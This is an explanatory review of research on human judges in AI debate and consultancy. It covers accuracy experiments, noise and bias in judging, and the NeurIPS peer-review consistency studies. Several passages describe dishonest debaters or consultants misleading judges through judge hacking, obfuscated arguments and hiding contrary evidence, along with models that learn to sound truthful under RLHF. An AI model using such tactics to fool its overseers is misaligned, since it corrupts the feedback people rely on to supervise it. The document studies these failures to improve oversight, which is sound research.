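# How reliable human judges are in AI debate and other adversarial oversight

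## The human judge in AI debate, and how judging error is described

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge reads the exchange and decides which is right, and the verdict serves as the training signal for both. Debate is one form of adversarial oversight, which means supervising an AI system by having another system attack its answers before a judge. Proponents of debate expect that people can judge arguments about questions too hard for them to answer alone. Much depends on the judge's accuracy, because a debater that wins through a judge's mistake gets the same reward as one that wins by being right.

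### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the method as a game with five steps:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins more often.

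The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing". One model can play both sides, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its opening answer. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a second model to predict people's verdicts and letting it decide most of the debates. In those debates, the human judges' habits would affect the debaters only through the second model's predictions.

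"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge swings back. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It does not need to cover beaches, prices or the weather in February, because Alice would have used a stronger line of attack if she had one. A short debate between two strong opponents is therefore evidence about all the arguments they left out.

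The theoretical case for debate rests on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can do only quick calculations, and who checks a single system's answer, can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With a second, perfect debater, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. If her total is false, her count for the lower or the upper half of the range must be false too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. After about thirty halvings they are arguing over one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The proof assumes that the judge gets this last check right, and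 a mistake there would reverse the verdict on the whole count.

### What the assumption asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. But a refutation wins only if the judge accepts it, so whether the claim holds depends as much on the judge as on the debaters.

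Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper describes several ways a judge might fail. People show belief bias, a tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think, so the opposing debater may be unable to correct a false belief that the judge held before the debate. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may have to check one inference between sentences full of unfamiliar terms. Some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, but a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues concluded that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough. They also distinguished an honest admission of ignorance, which is harmless, from a successful lie, which could be disastrous.

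Their one formal experiment used a machine as judge, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. The successful lies tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, which this judge was easily led to accept, while its errors on random pixels were more scattered. This is a small case of judge hacking, which means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

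Later work with people found a problem that even a careful judge may not escape, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that dishonest debaters could build long, complicated chains of argument that the honest side could not rebut briefly. Such a chain contains a flaw, but nobody can locate it within the limits of the debate.

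### Training from human feedback, and consultancy

Most current AI models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches the model to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

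Michael and colleagues compared debate with a baseline called consultancy, which they designed as a worst case of RLHF. The judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge reads the same amount in both protocols. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Several experiments have found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate. The comparison may overstate debate's advantage, though, because a real assistant is usually right more than half the time and is not told to lie. For that reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a version of consultancy that does not force the consultant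 to argue for a wrong answer.

### Judging as a research question

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed a research programme to address the doubt about judges. They saw debate as amplifying a judge's existing tendencies. It would improve the answers of a biased judge who gives up a bias once somebody exposes it, but worsen those of a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed. This implies that debate works when the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails otherwise. They called this only an intuition and warned that the threshold might vary by question.

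Irving and Askell proposed to start studying judges immediately, with people as debaters, because AI systems of the time could not yet argue in natural language. A useful test needs a known right answer, a plausible wrong one, debaters who know more than the judge, and no giveaway signs such as a liar's slower replies. The debaters must also lie well, or judges will look better than they would against a trained AI. In one informal trial on a computer science question, a lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell asked whether researchers can identify good judges without an answer key, whether skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training or teamwork improves it. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", modeled on the "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better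 than many professionals.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has since made "systematic human error" a heading in its research agenda. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes the problem of designing a process that trains a model towards good outputs when the model knows more than its raters, and when the quality of its outputs is knowable in principle even if the raters cannot see it. The suggested approaches include giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's ratings, letting raters talk before they decide, and using debate. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training yet remain "strikingly under-examined".

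In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. They chose tasks that both people and models find hard. The majority answer of three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for an AI model. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so their judgement still added something the model lacked.

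### What other kinds of judging can contribute

Experiments on debate with human judges are small. Michael and colleagues worked with 19 people, who took turns as debaters and judges. Debate tournaments, examination boards and scientific conferences have recorded far more verdicts, often with several people judging the same case, which is necessary for measuring disagreement. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 170 submissions to two separate committees, as Lawrence describes in *A Retrospective on the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. Essay marks can also be checked against a definitive mark, which is the mark senior examiners agree an answer deserves.

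Judging in debate tournaments, exams and peer review differs from judging in AI debate in several ways. Tournament organisers assign the sides, and judges reward the better debating, whether or not the position is true. In the 2018 proposal for AI debate, the systems choose their own answers and may even agree. Exposing one flaw is enough to win, whereas human competitors lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. In exams and peer review, no opponent points out mistakes to the judge. Examiners and reviewers also usually know the subject, while a judge in AI debate knows less than the debaters. Most importantly, none of these human judges faces an opponent that has practised against them over a long training run. The older fields can show how much judgments vary, and how biased they are, when nobody is systematically exploiting these weaknesses.

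### Noise and bias

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman, a psychologist, divides error into bias, which is the average of the errors, and noise, which is their variability. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land off target in the same area, so that a bystander could predict where the next shot will go. In judging, bias is error that leans the same way across judges or cases, and noise is scatter among verdicts on the same case, which should be identical.

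The two add up in a simple way, which *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives as

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an essay has a definitive mark of 60, and five examiners give it 58, 62, 64, 66 and 70. Their errors are −2, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The bias is the average error, which is 4. The noise is the standard deviation of the marks around their own average of 64, which is also 4. The mean squared error is 32, the sum of the squared bias (16) and the squared noise (16). Averaging the five marks removes the noise but not the bias, so the result is still 4 marks too high. The same calculation works for a debate judge who states a probability. If the right answer counts as 1, a judge who gives it 0.7 has an error of −0.3.

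A psychological bias can produce either bias in this sense or noise. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the weaknesses that a debater might use. This preference produces bias if all judges share it, but noise if some judges prefer shorter answers instead. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* reports that inconsistency tends to do more damage than cognitive bias in human judgement generally. That may not hold in AI debate, where training gives debaters a reason to look for errors that judges make repeatedly.

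Noise itself has three parts. The first is severity, or how harshly a judge scores on average compared with the others. The second is individual taste, since two equally strict examiners may prefer different essays. The third is variation from one occasion to the next, as when a tired judge decides differently from a rested one. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives examples from cancer treatment, where one doctor consistently marks out larger areas for radiation than a colleague, and another differs from colleagues only on certain types of tumour. Comparing many judges on the same cases shows how they differ in severity and how much they disagree on individual cases, but separating taste from occasion requires the same judge to see the same case twice.

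### The score model, agreement and calibration

A short equation puts these parts together:

score = quality of the case + severity of the judge + remainder

Severity here is negative for a harsh judge and positive for a lenient one. The remainder combines taste and occasion. Lawrence fitted this model to the 2014 NeurIPS reviews, whose scores ran from 1 to 10, and estimated a variance of 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for severity and 1.27 for the remainder. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would remove only about a sixth of the noise. Severity matters even less in a debate, because a judge who is equally harsh on both sides still picks the same winner.

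Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from the cases rather than the judges. For a single NeurIPS reviewer, it is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. This is also the correlation the model predicts between two reviewers' scores for the same papers.

Verdicts such as accept or reject call for a different measure, because two judges will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

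kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two NeurIPS committees both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101 and split on 43. They agreed on 74% of the papers, but two committees that each accepted about a quarter of submissions at random would agree on 61%, so kappa is about 0.33. The expected kappa can also be calculated from the score model. If scores follow a normal distribution and two reviewers each accept every paper they score above the average, the share of papers they agree on is ½ + arcsin(reliability)/π. With a reliability of 0.46, they would agree on 65% of papers, which gives a kappa of 0.30.

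Judges can agree and still be wrong, for instance when they all believe the same lie. "Quality" in the score model is whatever the judges respond to in common, which may not be what makes a case good. If every reviewer overrates confident prose, confidence counts as quality, and both reliability and kappa go up. If all five examiners had given the essay 64, they would have agreed perfectly and all been four marks out. Disagreement, however, sets a minimum error rate. When two judges split on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so judges who split on 30% of such questions are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, and only an outside standard can show whether judges who agree are right.

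Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct and 30% are still wrong. Under the score model with Lawrence's variances, a reviewer who scores one paper a point above another should be only about 67% sure that the higher-scored paper is better, in the model's sense of quality, and about 81% sure if the gap is two points.

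To encourage judges to report their confidence honestly, Michael and colleagues scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of debate. Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who puts 90% on an answer loses 0.15 points if it is right and 3.32 if it is wrong, while a judge who puts 50% on it loses 1 point either way. Judges score best, on average, when they state their true confidence.

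## How often human judges reach the right answer in AI debates

Researchers test how often debate leads human judges to the truth by staging debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit. Judges did better once the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Since 2025, researchers have also tested judges who hold a view before the debate begins.

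### Short debates about a text the judge could read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen hired writers each argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters and attached short extracts from the text. Writers earned a $0.10 bonus when a judge accepted a right answer they had defended and $0.50 when a judge accepted a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the text and decide.

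The extracts helped the judges, but adding arguments did not. On the largest group of questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the extracts, and 71.7% when they saw both extracts and arguments. The ranking was the same on the other questions. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected the format was at fault, because the two writers never replied to each other.

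Their next experiment therefore added a round of rebuttals. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 people in a pilot, and gave them five minutes per verdict and the option to abstain. With arguments and rebuttals, these judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. With only the story and the extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When a new reward scheme made it worthwhile to abstain below 75% confidence, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, because two raters gave a sample of them an average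 of more than 7 out of 10.

In both experiments, the judges could skim the story themselves. They got the right answer about two times in three from skimming alone, and about three times in four when they also had the extracts. To raise accuracy further, the arguments had to add something to what the judges could already see.

### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted verbatim quotations so that the judge could recognize them. The judge could also question the debaters and decide when to stop. General knowledge was little help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

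Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The best achievable score was probably about 92.5%, because the debaters considered some questions ambiguous or wrongly marked. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to consultancy's 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultancy did badly mainly because of dishonest consultants, who persuaded the judge of the wrong answer 40% of the time.

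Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It also debated poorly. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

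Debate regained its advantage over consultancy when the AI debaters improved. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Their software marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and they told judges to trust only those. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. In 953 verdicts on 47 questions, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 other questions, people who saw no arguments scored 60%. In earlier work, people who could read the full text scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected such readers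 to score somewhat higher on the questions used in their study, which excluded any that an unhurried reader had got wrong.

These results also help explain why the 2022 debates failed. Michael and colleagues had suggested three reasons why their own debates worked: the judge could not see the story, could ask questions, and could prolong the debate until satisfied. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and found the same accuracy whether or not judges could ask questions. That leaves the hidden story as the most likely reason, since debate helps a judge who has few other ways to learn the facts.

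The verified quotations also matter because, as Khan and colleagues point out, without them a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. In their tests with an AI judge, accuracy fell when debaters could not quote and was highest when they could only quote, without arguing. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The 88% therefore applies to a setting in which the judge knows the quotations are genuine.

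### Judges who start with a view

Many people already have opinions about public controversies, whereas a judge has none about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant and cited reference sources. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

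Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points with human judges across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lower end presumably comes from the climate claims, since the COVID-19 figure is 10 points.

Debate led to higher final accuracy than consultancy, by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the second difference could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups about equally, by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptical ones, but the groups responded differently to a consultant. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. This contrast is uncertain, because Rahman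 and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between a judge's prior beliefs and the protocol.

The most recent of these experiments is the largest by number of participants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people, each of whom judged only one case and so could not learn from earlier ones. The cases concerned ten technologies that most people know little about, including quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and those who chose the false one "erroneous". They aimed for similar numbers of each in every condition so that they could see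 how often debate corrects a mistaken judge and how often it misleads one who was right.

Participants then chose between two specific claims on the same subject and stated their confidence. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up because they were not viable. Next came the debate, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, with no hidden text and no verified quotations. The five conditions were:

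- consultancy (80 people)
- a debate, with the same question before and after (92 people)
- a debate, followed by a question about a different claim on the same technology (89 people)
- a debate, followed by a discussion among several human judges
- a debate, followed by a discussion between one human judge and two AI models

When the question stayed the same, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Erroneous judges gained most from debate, rising from 20.0% to 44.4%, while grounded judges rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. On a different claim about the same technology, judges scored 58.4% after the debate, but with 89 people this could be due to chance.

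The debate group's gain in accuracy should be interpreted cautiously because the group started below 50%. A debate that confused every judge into guessing would also have raised accuracy to about 50%. With 92 judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so that result alone is not clearly better than guessing or consultancy.

The switches between answers are stronger evidence. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 changed to the right answer. Of the 38 who were right, only 4 changed to the wrong one. If judges had been guessing, both groups would have switched at similar rates. The same calculation is possible for the mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment:

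| Judges | Protocol | Wrong at first who became right | Right at first who became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |

In both experiments, a single consultant corrected mistaken judges about as often as a debate did. Debate did better overall because it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. The opposing debater seems to serve mainly as protection against persuasive lies, which fits Michael and colleagues' finding that dishonest consultants often succeeded. This protection is most useful when the AI system is often wrong or dishonest. Rahman and colleagues did not find the same contrast among the sceptical judges, whose patterns of switching were similar under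 both protocols.

### What limits accuracy

A judge can reach the wrong answer because the necessary information never appears, the honest debater argues badly, or the judge misjudges a good argument. To find out which happens most, Michael et al. and Khan et al. reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per debate. The percentages imply that Michael et al. had about 24 such debates and Khan et al. about 57, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

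| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | not possible |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | not listed |
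| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | not listed | 26% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were the main limit on judges' accuracy. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the honest debater did not quote it or repeated an old quotation instead. Michael and colleagues also found that poor use of evidence was the most common single cause of errors, but their judges made more mistakes of their own than Khan and colleagues' judges did. In a third of the debates the honest debater lost, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. A rule requiring one more round would prevent this. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, so their judges could not stop after the first, and their selection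 and training of judges may have reduced some of the other mistakes.

Missing information was mostly a problem in consultancy. Judges failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' consultancies and 74% in Khan and colleagues'. The consultant quoted whatever supported the false answer and avoided evidence against it, and the judge could not tell whether any existed. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence.

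Labels of this kind depend on the person applying them. If a judge overlooks a decisive quotation, one reader may blame the judge's inattention and another the debater who buried it in a long paragraph. Changing the debaters and checking whether accuracy changes is more informative. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker models as debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and collected 519 verdicts on 32 questions. Judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 84% with human debaters and 78% with GPT-4, which also suggests that accuracy depends on the debaters, although the difference could be due to chance.

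Accuracy also varied between judges. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this apparent skill is probably luck, because these judges were picked out by their results, but the spread suggests that better judges could have avoided some of the remaining errors with the same debaters.

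The study of lost debates, however, shows only how the honest side could have won them, not how many of its wins would have been losses against a better liar. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their high accuracy may have been partly because dishonest debaters missed their best strategy or gave up too easily. They could not check this from the transcripts, because they would have had to think of lies that nobody told and guess whether the judge would have believed them. These experiments also cannot show whether the honest or the dishonest side gains more as debaters improve.

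When debaters cannot prove their facts, skill may not be enough for the honest one to win. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates on supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered commercial service in 1976. The opponent answered that the government could not have banned something that did not functionally exist. A judge who has never heard of Concorde has only the debaters' assertions to go on, and a source the judge could check would settle the matter. The lack of such sources probably contributed to the low accuracy in that experiment, though Carro and colleagues did not test the same debates with verified sources.

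### Why 88% and 58% are not comparable

Judges answered correctly 88% of the time in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 58% of the time in Carro and colleagues', but the experiments differed in almost everything that affects accuracy. The table gives the main results, and includes only the largest group of questions from the first experiment.

| Experiment | What the judge could rely on | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
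|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, extracts | 73.3% | 71.7% | not tested |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for 5 minutes, extracts | 74.8% | 72.2% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | about 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
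| Carro and colleagues | Debaters' statements only | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Some of the gap comes from the starting points. Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people with a false general belief, and their judges began at 41.3% accuracy, while people in Khan and colleagues' test without arguments scored 60%. The gap is still large when results are compared by the share of errors debate removed, which allows for this difference. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the error rate was 40% without debate and 12% with it, a reduction of 70%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 58.7% to 42.4%, a reduction of 28%.

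The evidence available to the judge is one likely reason for Carro and colleagues' lower score. Another is that people find it easier to form an opinion about an unfamiliar story than to give up one they already hold. Carro and colleagues suggest something similar when comparing their AI judges with Khan and colleagues'. Khan and colleagues' judges had also practised on seven batches of questions over five weeks, while Carro and colleagues' participants judged one case each. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, whereas Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, which no specialist in the relevant fields checked. The strength of the debaters cannot explain the lower score, because Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo.

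Comparisons within an experiment are safer, since the questions and judges are similar in both conditions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy by 10 percentage points in the experiments by Michael and colleagues (with human debaters), Khan and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues (on COVID-19 claims), and by 9 points in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The 9-point difference could be due to chance, and GPT-4's debates in 2023 showed no advantage over consultancy.

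## How much independent judges disagree

Accuracy figures alone cannot show how much of the judges' error is noise. Scientific conferences and examination boards have measured noise on a large scale by having different people judge the same case independently. Researchers have also collected many ratings of the same debate speeches.

### The 2014 NeurIPS experiment

The programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose the 170 papers for their 2014 experiment at random from 1,678 submissions. They split the reviewers into two committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees covered the necessary expertise. The area chairs knew which papers both committees were reviewing, but the reviewers did not. Authors answered each set of reviews separately. Before the results came out, Cortes predicted that the committees would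 disagree on 25% of the papers, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median forecast in a public poll was about 30%.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers (26%), in line with the forecasts. The public reaction focused on a more alarming figure from the same table, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted (49%), and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted (50%). With a different committee, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different.

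Both figures count the same disagreements but divide them by different totals. The 43 disputed papers are 26% of all the papers, and about half of them are on each committee's list of acceptances. Those lists are short, because each committee accepted only about 26% of the papers, so the disputed papers make up half of each list. In general,

share of accepted papers that would change = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

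which here is 0.26 / (2 × 0.26), or 0.5. At a conference that accepted half its submissions, the same disagreement rate would change only 26% of the acceptances. AI debate resembles this second case, because each side wins about half the time when the debaters are evenly matched. If judges disagreed on 26% of debates, a second judge would overturn about 26% of a debater's wins.

Rejections were more stable than acceptances, since each committee accepted only about 17.5% of the papers that the other rejected. The committees also agreed more often than chance would predict, since committees choosing at random would share only about a quarter of their acceptances. But the estimate that half the accepted papers would change is imprecise, because it rests on only about 43 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a rerun could accept anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of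 the accepted papers again.

### How much of a score is opinion

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted the score model to about 6,000 scores. Quality and the remainder had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so about half the variation not due to severity was subjective opinion that other reviewers did not share. They did not find this surprising, because reviewers assess novelty as well as rigour and may weigh the two differently.

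Cortes and Lawrence then simulated a conference with these variances and three reviewers per paper. In the simulation, two committees shared about 62% of their acceptances, compared with 50% in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that the gap could be due to chance, or could exist because the simulation left out the discussions that preceded real decisions.

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, which suggests a further explanation. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.50 they derive from the model, but 0.50 is the correlation the model predicts between two individual reviewers. Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels some of their individual opinions, so the model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, between committees. If scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts its top quarter, committees share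 about 64% of their acceptances at a correlation of 0.75 and about 51% at 0.55, which is almost exactly the overlap that occurred.

The two committees therefore agreed less than the scores within each committee would suggest. This may be because reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and their opinions converged. In the model, this convergence would appear as the quality of the paper, even though a separate committee would not share the resulting opinion. If so, agreement within a panel that has discussed a paper overstates how well its verdict would match an independent panel's.

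Cortes and Lawrence also compared scores with the number of citations each paper had seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Selection may explain some of the contrast, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrower range of scores tends to lower the correlation. Citations also measure a paper's influence rather than its correctness.

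### The 2021 repeat

By 2021, submissions to NeurIPS had risen to 9,122, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. This time, nobody on the committees knew that any paper was a duplicate. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, while random decisions would be expected to produce 35.1% disagreement. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that growth had made the process noisier.

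The fall from 26% to 23% probably does not mean that reviewing improved. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and the 23% figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Leaving them out also lowers kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, from 0.34 to 0.31. Kappa was 0.33 in 2014.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the disputed papers to read the other committee's reviews, and received answers about 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the respondent thought the other committee was right. The disagreement rate fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses, such as a rejection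 that the area chair had marked as close to acceptance, as agreement.

In some disputed cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. This kind of disagreement should be less common in AI debate, where the opponent has a reason to point out the problem to every judge. Debate helps less with borderline cases, where the judges know the same facts but weigh them differently.

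The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. These choices also depend on things like how broadly a paper appeals. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the members of each committee all agreed with one another.

Reviewers also differ in their reasons. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares the points that the two committees made about accepted papers from the 2021 experiment. Even with a loose definition of a match, only 40.4% of conceptual claims and 30.9% of concrete ones had a match from the other committee. An AI model, Grok 4.5, then checked the claims about 101 papers against the published versions. It rejected about 34% of the claims on which it reached a clear verdict, and it rejected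 claims that both committees had made about as often as claims that only one had made. The 34% probably overstates the reviewers' errors, because some authors had added missing material after the review.

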